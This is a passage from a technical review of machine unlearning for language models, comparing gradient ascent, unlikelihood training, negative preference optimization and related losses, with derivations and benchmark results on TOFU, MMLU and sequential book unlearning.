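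The claim about size has the weakest support in their own results. They argue that ascent is too disruptive for small classifiers but that a large language model has capacity to spare. But in the early trial, the first loss alone made OPT answer normal questions with nonsense too. The largest of the three models also lost the most reward on normal questions under ascent without mismatch, though its training settings were different. Jang and colleagues provide better evidence, since their largest model kept most of its abilities and their smallest did not. However, they were unlearning 32 passages, a much narrower task than unlearning harmfulness.

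### What each group wanted to remove

Like the dialogue researchers, Yao and colleagues trained against prompts paired with replies that the model should not give. Their forget set did not have to come from the model's training data, because it represented harmfulness in general. Likewise, most of the malicious replies that He and Glass had provoked from their Ubuntu model were not in its training data. Both groups needed a method that would work on examples it had not trained on, so both tested their methods on new ones.

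Jang and colleagues wanted to remove particular passages that were definitely in the model's training data. They saw the spread of unlearning to similar text as an interesting side effect, not a goal, since a person who asks a company to forget one email has not asked it to make the model worse at emails in general.

The two aims have different ideal scores. A dialogue researcher wants no malicious replies. In Golatkar and colleagues' test with 100 pictures, the ideal error rate was 15.3%, the rate a classifier would get if it had never seen them. A much higher rate would also have been a failure. Golatkar and colleagues call one such failure the Streisand effect, after the way an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it. If a classifier responds to the forgotten pictures in a way it never would to unfamiliar ones, an attacker can tell which pictures it was meant to forget.

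Jang and colleagues' stopping rule sets an upper limit but no lower one. Their largest model ended with an extraction likelihood of 1.6% on the forgotten passages, compared with 5.5% on passages it had never seen. This looks like a safety margin for privacy, but by Golatkar and colleagues' standard the unlearning may have gone too far. Yao and colleagues deliberately went further still, because they had no retrained model to match and wanted outputs as different as possible from the harmful replies.

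### Who cites whom

Yao and colleagues used the same kind of data as the dialogue researchers and an update that He and Glass had published four years earlier, but the citations do not show that they built on that work. Among the dialogue papers, Welleck and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite He and Glass. Jang and colleagues, Ilharco and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues cite none of those three papers.

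The unlearning researchers either credit gradient ascent to earlier unlearning work or give no source for it. Ilharco and colleagues cite Golatkar and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Tarun and colleagues. Yao and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Thudi and colleagues. Jang and colleagues mention Golatkar and colleagues as background on image classifiers, but present the reversed loss as their own proposal. Golatkar and colleagues give no source for NegGrad, and their reference list does not include He and Glass. They describe NegGrad only as one of several baselines that "may intuitively provide some degree of forgetting".

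A later review, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), gives a similar history. It describes unlearning as a method used mostly on image classifiers and recently adapted to language models, and discusses Jang's and Yao's methods as examples.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which replaces gradient ascent with a gentler loss, cites yet another inspiration, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected replies. Negative preference optimization drops the accepted reply and treats the text to forget as the rejected one.

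The two groups of researchers are linked only indirectly. The closest link is *Quark*, a 2022 paper on "reinforced unlearning" of unwanted text, which has Sean Welleck among its authors. Ilharco and colleagues cite it. Yao and colleagues explain in a footnote that it falls outside their topic because it needs positive examples. They follow it in how they measure fluency, but there is no documented influence on their loss. Ilharco and colleagues also thank a Margaret Li, probably the first author of *Don't Say That!*, for discussion and feedback, and Jang and colleagues tested their models on dialogue collections from the Facebook group behind that paper. The idea could have spread through any of these links, but there is no sign that it did.

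Missing citations are weak evidence on their own, because researchers often overlook relevant work. The February 2024 version of Yao and colleagues' paper does not cite Jang and colleagues either, although both groups work in the same field and Jang and colleagues had published gradient ascent on language models more than a year earlier. He and Glass, Jang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues each describe their work as the first, or among the first, of its kind.

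The use of gradient ascent is little evidence that unlearning researchers borrowed from the dialogue work, because anyone who knows that training lowers the loss on a text can think of raising it to undo the training. In code, this takes only a minus sign. The unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p), is more distinctive, so using it would have suggested borrowing even without a citation. Jang and colleagues, Ilharco and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all reversed the ordinary loss instead, so they probably arrived at the method independently of the dialogue work.

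## Why does gradient ascent diverge where the unlikelihood loss levels off?

Gradient ascent and the unlikelihood loss both make an unwanted token less probable. Once the token is very rare, the unlikelihood loss barely pushes it down further, but gradient ascent pushes hardest at that point. Ascent can therefore keep changing the model long after the unwanted text has become practically impossible.

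### Two pushes on the same logit

Let z be the logit of the unwanted token and p its probability. With the softmax function, a small rise in z raises p by p(1 - p) times as much. The chain rule then gives the slope of each objective with respect to z:

- Gradient ascent minimises log p, which has a slope of 1/p with respect to p. Its slope with respect to z is p(1 - p)/p = 1 - p.
- Unlikelihood minimises -log(1 - p), which has a slope of 1/(1 - p) with respect to p. Its slope with respect to z is p(1 - p)/(1 - p) = p.

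Training moves z against the slope, so ascent pushes the logit down with a strength of 1 - p and unlikelihood pushes it down with a strength of p. The unlikelihood push is therefore the ascent push multiplied by p/(1 - p). The same factor applies to every other logit, and to every parameter of the model:

∇[-log(1 - p)] = p/(1 - p) × ∇log p

For a single token, both methods move the model in the same direction and differ only in strength. The values below are calculated from these formulas, not measured.

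| p | Ascent push, 1 - p | Unlikelihood push, p | Factor, p/(1 - p) | log p | -log(1 - p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | -0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | -4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | -9.21 | 0.0001 |

When the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, the gradient from the unlikelihood loss is nine times as large as the gradient from ascent. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.0001, the gradient from ascent is about 10,000 times as large as the one from unlikelihood.

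The last two columns show how much further each method's objective can fall. Every tenfold drop in p lowers log p by another 2.3, without limit, so ascent can always reduce its objective further. The unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of 0 at p = 0, and it is already almost there at p = 0.0001. In Yao and colleagues' early trial, ascent took the loss on harmful replies above 60. For a single token, a loss of 60 means a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, and even there the gradient of ascent's objective with respect to the token's logit has a magnitude of almost exactly 1.

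Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and each training step changes each logit by a tenth of its gradient. Under gradient ascent, the unwanted token's logit is about 19 below the other's after 100 steps, 199 below after 1,000 and 1,999 below after 10,000. Under unlikelihood, the gaps after the same numbers of steps are about 2.9, 5.3 and 7.6, and the unwanted token's probability falls to about 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. Unlikelihood never stops moving the logits entirely, because softmax cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the movement slows as the loss levels off.

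He and Glass derived negative training from minimising an expected risk, whose gradient with respect to a token's logit is p(1 - p), where p is the token's probability. For a rare token, the unlikelihood loss has almost the same gradient.

The fading of the unlikelihood penalty is a drawback when the unwanted text is a whole reply. In the "i hate you" example, unlikelihood penalises "hate" least because it is the least probable word. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on "hate", with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.8 for "i", 0.5 for "you" and 0.4 for the end marker.

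### Adding ordinary training

Developers normally combine the unlikelihood loss with ordinary training. Welleck and colleagues worked out the combined push on each logit for their token-level loss, where the model should produce one token and avoid another after the same text. With a single negative candidate of probability p(neg), the push on the logit of token i, which has probability p(i), is

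x(i) - m(i) p(i)

Here x(i) is 1 for the true next token and 0 for every other token. A positive result raises the logit and a negative one lowers it. The multiplier m(i) is

- 1 + α for the negative candidate
- 1 - α p(neg)/(1 - p(neg)) for every other token

Setting α to 0 removes the penalty, so every multiplier is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary push, x(i) - p(i). The factor p/(1 - p) appears again in the second multiplier because the penalty pushes up all the tokens it does not target.

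With α = 1, the second multiplier is 0.75 when the negative candidate has a probability of 0.2. The true token's logit rises and the remaining tokens' logits fall, though less than in ordinary training. At a probability of 0.5, the multiplier is zero and the remaining tokens' logits get no push. Above 0.5, it is negative, and every logit except the negative candidate's rises. At 0.6, the candidate's logit gets a push of -1.2, while a true token with a probability of 0.1 gets +1.05 and the remaining tokens get +0.15 in total. For any α, the multiplier is zero at a probability of 1/(1 + α), so a larger α lowers this threshold.

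As the candidate's probability approaches zero, so does the push on its logit, and the other multipliers return to 1. What remains is ordinary training. If ascent replaces unlikelihood in the same setting, with equal weights on both terms, the combined loss is

-log p(true) + log p(neg) = z(neg) - z(true)

because the softmax denominators cancel. This loss is just the difference between two logits. Its push is +1 on the true token and -1 on the unwanted one at every step, however far apart they already are. Adding ordinary training on the same text therefore does nothing to bring ascent to a halt.

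With replies labelled as bad, the good examples usually belong to other prompts, so neither calculation describes the whole of training. The good examples limit the penalty's effect only through the parameters that the two kinds of text share.

### Catastrophic collapse

*Negative Preference Optimization* named what happens when gradient ascent continues by itself "catastrophic collapse". Its tests used TOFU, a set of questions and answers written by GPT-4 about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each author. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on the whole set and then tried to make it forget some of the authors.

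When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, gradient ascent raised the model's forgetting score very briefly before the score collapsed. Meanwhile, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero, its predictions moved rapidly away from the original model's, and it began to write gibberish.

A model that forgets more can score worse on TOFU's forget quality metric. The metric compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the remaining authors, using a statistical test of whether certain scores from the two models could come from the same distribution. TOFU counts a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model that gives the true answers a probability of practically zero fails the test because it behaves very differently from one that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

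The researchers attribute the collapse to gradient ascent updates that do not shrink. In a simple classifier, each ascent step still changes the parameters by about the same amount after the probability of an example's label is near zero. The early steps may bring the model closer to the retrained one, but the later steps overshoot it and keep moving the model away.

### A push that fades with the whole response

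Negative preference optimization (NPO) is direct preference optimization without the accepted reply. What remains is a loss on the text to forget, measured against the original model. Let r be the response's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and let b be a positive setting that the paper calls β. The loss is

(2/b) log(1 + r^b)

and its gradient is

2r^b/(1 + r^b) × ∇log P(response | prompt)

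The first part is a weight on the second, which is the ascent gradient. At the start of training, r and the weight are both 1, so NPO takes the same step as ascent. As the response becomes less probable than it was originally, r and the weight both fall towards zero. The loss also has a lower bound of zero, which it approaches but never reaches.

The setting b controls how soon the push fades. With b = 0.1, when log r is -10, the response is about 22,000 times less probable than before, but the weight is still 0.54. When log r is -50, r^b is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and the weight is about 0.013. In a 20-token answer, a log r of -50 means each token has become about 12 times less probable on average. As b shrinks towards zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer, and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

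NPO's weight and unlikelihood's factor p/(1 - p) both shrink as the unwanted text becomes less probable, but they measure this differently. Unlikelihood's factor depends on a single token's current probability, so a token that the original model gave a probability of 0.01 is pushed down only weakly from the first step. NPO's weight starts at 1 however improbable the response was under the original model.

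NPO also gives every token in a response the same weight. Suppose a model must forget that an invented author was born in a certain town, and training has already made the town's name extremely improbable. NPO then barely penalises any word in the sentence, including "was born in". Unlikelihood stops penalising the name but keeps penalising "was born in" as long as those words remain probable. In this respect NPO is better suited to removing a fact, because it can stop penalising ordinary words once the fact has gone.

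*Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) analyzes logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, when the examples to forget are few and nearly unrelated to one another. It proves that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The two-token example above shows the same contrast between ascent and unlikelihood.

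The theorem helps explain the TOFU experiments but does not predict their results, because its proof assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW. This optimiser rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, AdamW largely cancels the effect, so the steps may not get smaller as the weight fades. The fading weight still makes forgotten examples count for less than those the model has yet to forget, and for less than any ordinary training in the same loss.

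### What NPO achieved on TOFU

A small synthetic experiment comes closest to the conditions of the theorem. It used a two-way classifier trained on 200 points to forget and 1,000 to retain, and ran each unlearning method for 2,000 steps of gradient descent. Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model on the points to forget, but kept moving away from it on the retained points, even when the loss included an ordinary training term for those points. With the same term added, NPO drifted away slowly and then stabilised.

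On TOFU, the researchers averaged results over five runs and used each method's results from the epoch (pass through the data) where its forget quality was highest. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, some of the rival methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. Gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth training step and then got much worse. The 1% task is the easiest to pass, partly because a statistical test on only 40 questions has little chance of detecting a difference.

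When the forget set was 5% of the data, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. That model's answers about the forgotten authors were wrong but fluent, and often followed the same sentence pattern as the true answers. The gradient-ascent models tended to repeat words or write nonsense.

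Choosing the best epoch favored gradient ascent, which was at its best only briefly. A developer could find that epoch on TOFU because the benchmark supplies a retrained model for comparison. In practice, developers would have no such model, and the researchers found no clear pattern in when to stop ascent.

Ordinary training on the retain set mattered more when there was more to forget. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, raising the weight of this training from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability. The researchers suggest that ordinary training preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, and that together they bring the model closer to a retrained one. Raising the weight further, to 5, made forgetting worse. With weights of 5 and 12, NPO also passed the test when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

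### When a bounded loss still damages the model

More recent comparisons are less favourable to NPO. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, that had unlearned biological knowledge that could be used in weapons. The table shows three measures of what the models could still do: their accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question; how many general-knowledge questions they answered correctly; and how often they followed instructions.

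| Model | MMLU | Correct answers | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| Ascent with ordinary training | 42.6% | 53 | 0% |
| NPO | 43.7% | 53 | 0% |
| SimNPO | 49.5% | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| RMU | 57.5% | 1,597 | 98.4% |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not need the original model for comparison. RMU instead scrambles the model's internal response to the forget set. By these measures, NPO did about as much damage as ascent with ordinary training. Their identical scores of 53 and 0% are probably the lowest a broken model can get, so we can't tell from them which method did more damage.

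Gu and colleagues downloaded these models ready-made, so the result may reflect other developers' settings as much as the loss. On a second model with 8 billion parameters, NPO lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 50.6% and gradient ascent lowered it to 46.2%, while SimNPO made the model almost completely stop following instructions. Which bounded loss does better evidently depends a good deal on the model and the training.

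A bounded loss limits how long training keeps lowering a response's probability, but not the harm done before that effect fades. This explains NPO's damage better than Gu and colleagues' claim that its loss grows without limit, as in gradient ascent. Their claim is mistaken because the formula they give tends to zero as r falls. With a small b, NPO stays close to gradient ascent until the response is thousands of times less probable than before. The unlikelihood loss is also bounded, yet in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment it still left a model with very low accuracy on a basic language test.

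### Why researchers now leave out plain ascent

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, compared 14 unlearning methods but excluded plain gradient ascent, which they call a "degenerate boundary case, not a method". Ascent has no minimum to reach and no ordinary training to balance it, so it never settles into a finished model that they could compare with the others.

They did run gradient ascent as a demonstration. Within roughly ten steps, the loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds, and by the end the model scored zero on general ability. The test is narrow because it used a single 1-billion-parameter model that had already undergone unlearning with a variant of NPO. Still, the result agrees with the collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*, which started from a larger model that had not undergone any unlearning.

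The 14 methods include ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Here, too, ascent's push on the unwanted text does not fade, so whether training settles depends on how strongly the retain set counteracts it. In these experiments, general ability held up in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters but collapsed at 8 billion.

Yin and colleagues call a loss "token-saturating" if its push on a token's logit falls to zero as the token's probability, p, does. NPO and most of its variants in the 14-method panel meet this definition in practice. So does JensUn, which minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure, between the model's output and a target that gives the unwanted token almost no probability. When p is small, JensUn's push is roughly proportional to p. The unlikelihood loss is not in the panel, but it also meets the definition because its push is p itself.

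UNDIAL stops in a different way, by giving each token to forget a target probability. It takes the original model's predictions, lowers the token's logit by a fixed amount, and trains the model to match the result. If the model being trained gives the token probability p and the target is q, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit is p - q. Training therefore lowers the logit while p is above q and raises it if p falls below q.

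### The price of stopping early

A loss whose gradient fades can also leave too much of the unwanted information in the model. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 examples from the forget set and then tested it on the rest. Whichever unlearning method they had used, the model recovered a substantial part of what it had supposedly forgotten.

To find out why, they compared the true token with its strongest rival at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In a 1-billion-parameter model retrained without the forgotten authors, the rival was typically about 55 times as probable as the true token. In models unlearned with the 14 methods, it was at most about 10 times as probable, and in some cases the two were nearly equal. Across three model sizes, this ratio was lower than in the retrained model for 41 of 42 unlearned models. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter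 gradient-ascent model that had lost its general ability.

For NPO and similar losses, Yin and colleagues argue that the push on a forgotten token fades while ordinary training on the retain set keeps preserving the shared language, so the two forces balance before the model reaches the retrained model's level. This can't be the whole explanation, because UNDIAL and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training stopped in the same range, and their pushes don't fade in this way. For those methods, Yin and colleagues assume the balance without deriving it.

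They propose an extra round of training in which the push stays strong as long as the gap between the true token and the competing token is smaller than in the retrained model, and fades once the gap is larger. On the 1-billion-parameter models, this lowered the overlap between the true answers and those recovered with 20 examples from 0.41 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The extra training also lowered the average score for general ability from 0.27 to 0.11. It usually made the rival tokens far more probable than in the retrained model, which can make forgotten examples recognisable by how thoroughly the model avoids them. All 14 models had failed TOFU's main test of forgetting before the extra training, including NPO, despite its success on Llama 2 in 2024, and 12 still failed afterwards.

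### What a direct comparison would need

None of the three unlearning papers includes the unlikelihood loss in its experiments, and Welleck and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and decoding methods but not with gradient ascent. So the claim that unlikelihood training is more stable than gradient ascent is based on the mathematics and on separate experiments, which used different models, data and amounts of training.

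In those experiments, dialogue researchers also always combined unlikelihood with ordinary training, whereas the worst failures of ascent came from running it alone. When He and Glass combined ascent with ordinary training and a stopping rule, it did their Ubuntu model little harm. A fair test would use the same starting model, negative examples, retain set and optimiser for both losses. It would also have to try several learning rates and penalty weights, since ascent could look stable for a while if it were weak enough, and a strong enough unlikelihood penalty could still do damage.

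## How do these methods damage fluency, and what limits the damage?

Training against bad text can make a model worse at ordinary text in three ways. Lowering the probability of a bad word raises the probability of other words, which the developer doesn't choose. Most words in a bad text are harmless, but a penalty on the whole text makes them less probable too. Because a model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, a change aimed at one text also alters its predictions on other texts.

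### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary is given "you are a total" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "idiot", 0.3 to "moron" and 0.1 to "star". Annotators have marked "idiot" as bad. In one training step with a step size of 1 on the logits, gradient ascent lowers the logit of "idiot" by 1 - 0.6 = 0.4 and raises each of the others by that word's probability. Unlikelihood training multiplies all three changes by p/(1 - p), where p is the probability of "idiot", so here they are 1.5 times as large.

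| | "idiot" | "moron" | "star" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

"Moron" gains the most probability under both losses. It goes from three times as probable as "star" to about 3.7 times under gradient ascent and 4 times under unlikelihood. Neither loss has a term that distinguishes "moron" from "star", so the gains depend only on the probabilities the model already assigned.

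Penalising a bad word that is already improbable has a stranger effect. Suppose that after "have a lovely" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "day", 0.3 to "evening" and 0.1 to "funeral", and the developer penalises "funeral".

| | "day" | "evening" | "funeral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ascent, one step | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Ascent, five steps | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
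| Unlikelihood, one step | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Unlikelihood, five steps | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Nobody penalised "evening", but five steps of ascent almost eliminate it. Each step raises the logit of "day" by more than that of "evening", so "day" pulls ahead and takes probability from both of the other words. Unlikelihood moves the words in the same directions, but much more slowly, because its factor here starts at only 0.11. (Both tables come from the formulas, not from an experiment.)

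Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term "squeezing effect" for the way gradient ascent shifts probability between labels. They prove that, for a simple classifier, a step of ascent always lowers the probability of the penalised label and raises that of the most probable other label. The remaining labels usually gain probability if they were already probable and lose it otherwise. The effect tends to be stronger when a few labels hold most of the probability, as they often do in a trained language model, and when the penalised label was improbable to begin with.

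That last tendency matters for anyone working from a list of forbidden sentences, since the model may hardly ever produce most of them. The rule that He and Glass used, skipping a reply once it became improbable enough, would have limited squeezing.

### Looking for the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make an accepted reply more probable and a rejected one less probable. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with paired replies. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many possible replies, including the accepted and rejected ones, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. Almost all of these replies became less probable, even the accepted ones.

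Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability must have gone elsewhere. The researchers noted which next word the model ranked first at each point in the accepted replies. The log-probability of these top-ranked words rose from -113 to -63 within eight passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the accepted replies from -130 to -90.

Choosing the top-ranked word at each step does not necessarily produce a good reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model is more likely to repeat phrases as it puts more probability on its top-ranked word. This process, called squeezing, could also explain why most of Yao and colleagues' unlearned models wrote one character again and again, although the evidence for it in real language models comes from preference training, not unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends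 the analysis, lists machine unlearning among the methods that push probabilities down in the same way.

Squeezing can occur under DPO even though DPO's push weakens as the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the squeezing to rejected replies that already have a low probability under the model. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected reply can remain disproportionately large.

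Ren and Sutherland propose a remedy in which the model gets ordinary training on both the accepted and the rejected replies before DPO. The rejected replies are then no longer improbable when DPO starts to penalize them. They had ChatGPT and Claude compare the resulting models with ones trained in the usual way. Before DPO, the new version won 47% of comparisons according to each judge. After four passes of DPO it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six passes 67% and 54%. The method makes sense when the rejected replies are decent answers that people liked slightly less. With toxic replies, it would first teach the chatbot the insults and then rely on DPO to remove them.

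### Supplying a replacement

A more direct remedy is to train the model on what to say instead. CRINGE does this one word at a time, by raising the probability of another word from the model's top five. Yao and colleagues trained the model to give unrelated replies or a fixed refusal. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each text to forget with several acceptable ones.

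The experiments on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, used the most similar examples from the retain set, or a safe reply such as "I don't know" where nothing was similar enough. For the experiments on news articles and Harry Potter, GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless text on a similar subject.

Ordinary label smoothing trains a model towards a slightly blurred target, such as 80% for the right label and 10% for each of two others. Pang and colleagues apply the same formula to ascent. With K texts in a group, of which one is to be forgotten, and a smoothing rate r, the weights are

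- -(1 - r(K - 1)/K) on the text to forget
- -r/K on each acceptable text

A negative weight means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. When r is 0, only the text to forget has any weight, which is plain ascent. When r is positive, the acceptable texts get negative weights, so the model unlearns them too. It learns them only when r is negative. With three acceptable texts and r at -0.8, for example, each has a weight of 0.2 and the text to forget has a weight of -1.6. The ascent therefore becomes stronger as well, and nothing makes it fade. (The paper's formula for the combined loss seems to use the opposite sign for the acceptable texts, so its description of the method is not fully consistent.)

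The task was to forget 1% of TOFU's authors (40 questions). The table compares plain ascent with the negative rate that gave the best forget quality on each model. Ties went to the rate with the highest utility. Forget quality is again a p-value, and a value above 0.05 is a pass. Utility measures general ability on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Utility before | Ascent: forget quality | Ascent: utility | Smoothed: forget quality | Smoothed: utility |
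|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.624 | 0.007 | 0.599 | 0.007 | 0.603 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.511 | 0.054 | 0.485 | 0.405 | 0.475 |
| Phi 1.5B | 0.520 | 0.054 | 0.506 | 0.097 | 0.512 |

Smoothing clearly improved forgetting on OPT but slightly reduced utility. On Llama 2 it made no difference to forget quality, and both versions failed the test. The gain on Phi, from 0.054 to 0.097, is smaller than it looks because these are consecutive possible p-values for a test with 40 questions.

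This task can't show whether the method cures the instability of ascent, as Pang and colleagues claim, because plain ascent lowered the three models' utility by only 0.014 to 0.026, which left very little damage to prevent. A harder test would use a forget set large enough to make plain ascent collapse. The developer also has to find a good rate by trial. The researchers derive a formula for the rate that makes a single update as small as possible, but that rate changes as the model changes, so they used one rate for the whole run.

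### Harmless words in harmful sentences

A replacement gives the model somewhere to move probability, but a penalty on a whole sentence still falls on "you", "are" and the end-of-sentence marker. Unlikelihood is worse than ascent here because it pushes less on improbable words and more on predictable ones, which in fluent text are mostly grammatical words. In the "i hate you" example, only 1.5% of unlikelihood's total push falls on "hate", compared with 37% for ascent.

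He and Glass dealt with this by exempting a fixed list of seven common tokens. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, instead sort the words of each text to forget into unwanted words and general words. In a sentence about where an author was born, the city is unwanted and "was born in" is general. They tried two ways of sorting:

- They asked ChatGPT to read the answer and pick out the unwanted words.
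- They hid one word at a time and had DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the rest of the sentence. If DistilBERT guessed correctly, the word counted as general.

ChatGPT balanced forgetting and general ability better than DistilBERT on TOFU. DistilBERT was the practical choice for the Harry Potter books, which were too long for ChatGPT to read at once.

The guessing test works well for private facts, because nobody can guess a stranger's birthplace from grammar. It would probably work poorly for insults, because many are stock phrases. In "Go to hell", for example, a model could easily guess "hell" and classify it as general.

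### What it takes to spare the general words

Leaving the general words out of the penalty did not protect them. On the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors, negative preference optimization (NPO) reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a drop of about 86%. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT had picked out, utility still dropped by 74%. The model's loss on the general words rose during training even though the penalty no longer applied to them.

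They therefore added ordinary likelihood training on the general words. This kept the loss on those words low, and utility fell much more slowly.

They also replaced NPO's penalty. NPO lowers a word's probability, which training can achieve by raising the logits of other words as well as by lowering the word's own. Their version depends only on the unwanted words' own logits. If d is the average amount by which these have fallen since unlearning began, and b is a positive setting, the loss is

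(2/b) log(1 + e^(-bd))

As with NPO, the push starts at full strength and fades as d grows. In the "you are a total" example, one step changes the probabilities to about 0.36 for "idiot", 0.48 for "moron" and 0.16 for "star". "Moron" still gains most, but it remains exactly three times as probable as "star". In the "have a lovely" example, "evening" rises from 0.30 to 0.32 instead of falling. The loss therefore avoids squeezing when training adjusts the logits directly. In a real model, all the logits depend on shared parameters, so lowering one can also change the others.

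With both changes, Llama 2 reached a forget quality above 0.9 when trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Utility stayed above 85% at 1% and 5%, and was 70% at 10%. Gradient ascent failed completely at 10%, even with ChatGPT's word selection. As in the NPO study, these results come from the epoch where each method's forget quality peaked.

### How a penalty on one text reaches another

The general words lost probability without any direct penalty because the model predicts them with the same parameters as the unwanted ones. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one small training step on another text as a product of three parts:

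change in log-probabilities on text B ≈ -η × A(B) × K(B, A-text) × G(A-text)

The "A-text" is the text used for training, and η (eta) is the learning rate. G is the push that the loss gives to the logits on that text. K measures how much a parameter change that alters the logits on one text also alters them on the other. A(B) converts the change in logits on text B into a change in log-probabilities, which is small when K is near zero and larger when K is large.

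The choice of loss affects G, but K depends on the model. In the DPO experiment, paraphrases of the rejected replies became less probable although the model had never trained on them. A developer who wants to suppress insults needs this generalisation, because otherwise training against "you are stupid" would do nothing about "you are so stupid". But polite sentences beginning with "you are" also resemble the insult, so a penalty that generalises well to new insults can easily make those sentences less probable too.

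### Unlearning ten books in a row

Small changes can also accumulate. A company that removes text on request has to do so repeatedly, and each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have altered. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, simulated this with ten books from Project Gutenberg. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all ten, then had it unlearn them one at a time, with one pass through each book.

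The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the exam with four options per question, and a score out of 10 for conversation quality. Before unlearning, the model scored 66.2% on MMLU and 8.18 for conversation.

| Method | MMLU after 1 book | After 5 | After 10 | Conversation after 1 book | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.2% | 31.0% | 20.0% | 8.17 | 7.57 | 7.43 |
| Ascent with mismatch and drift penalty | 65.4% | 64.0% | 60.8% | 8.00 | 4.94 | 4.48 |
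| NPO | 66.0% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 8.19 | 8.03 | 8.00 |
| Task vector | 66.2% | 48.9% | 0% | 8.20 | 8.19 | 3.92 |
| Dou and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 64.3% | 60.2% | 8.23 | 8.14 | 8.02 |

Under gradient ascent, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.5821 after the first book to 0.3102 after the fifth. Guessing would give about 0.25, so the model had lost most of its measurable knowledge. By the tenth book, accuracy was below chance, perhaps because the model often failed to give a valid option. The decline slowed after the fifth book, but the researchers also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value then.

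Despite all this damage, gradient ascent removed very little memorised text. Before unlearning, the word overlap between the model's continuations of *Sherlock Holmes* and the real text was 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.235 for books it was not trained to forget. Ascent lowered the Holmes figure to 0.250 and reduced the model's MMLU score by eight points. The model had evidently not memorised much of the book, so there was little to remove, but ascent still trained it against every word.

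The second model, Mistral 7B, broke down in a different order. Gradient ascent on the first three books barely changed its MMLU accuracy but lowered its conversation score from 7.46 to 3.91, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. After the fourth book, the model scored zero on everything.

Jang and colleagues found that unlearning in several batches did less harm than unlearning everything at once, but their batches contained short passages and they stopped unlearning each one early. Dou and colleagues used whole books and always completed the pass. Repeated unlearning requests may therefore be manageable if each is small and has a stopping rule.

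Dou and colleagues' method fine-tunes the model on the book to be unlearned, and on mismatched openings and continuations from it, but updates only the parameters with unusually large gradients. It then subtracts the resulting change from the model's weights, as with a task vector. General ability fell faster when the researchers removed the restriction on parameters. Even with the restriction, the model lost six points on MMLU after unlearning ten books, and text from earlier books sometimes became easier to recover as the model unlearned later ones.

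### How far retained text helps

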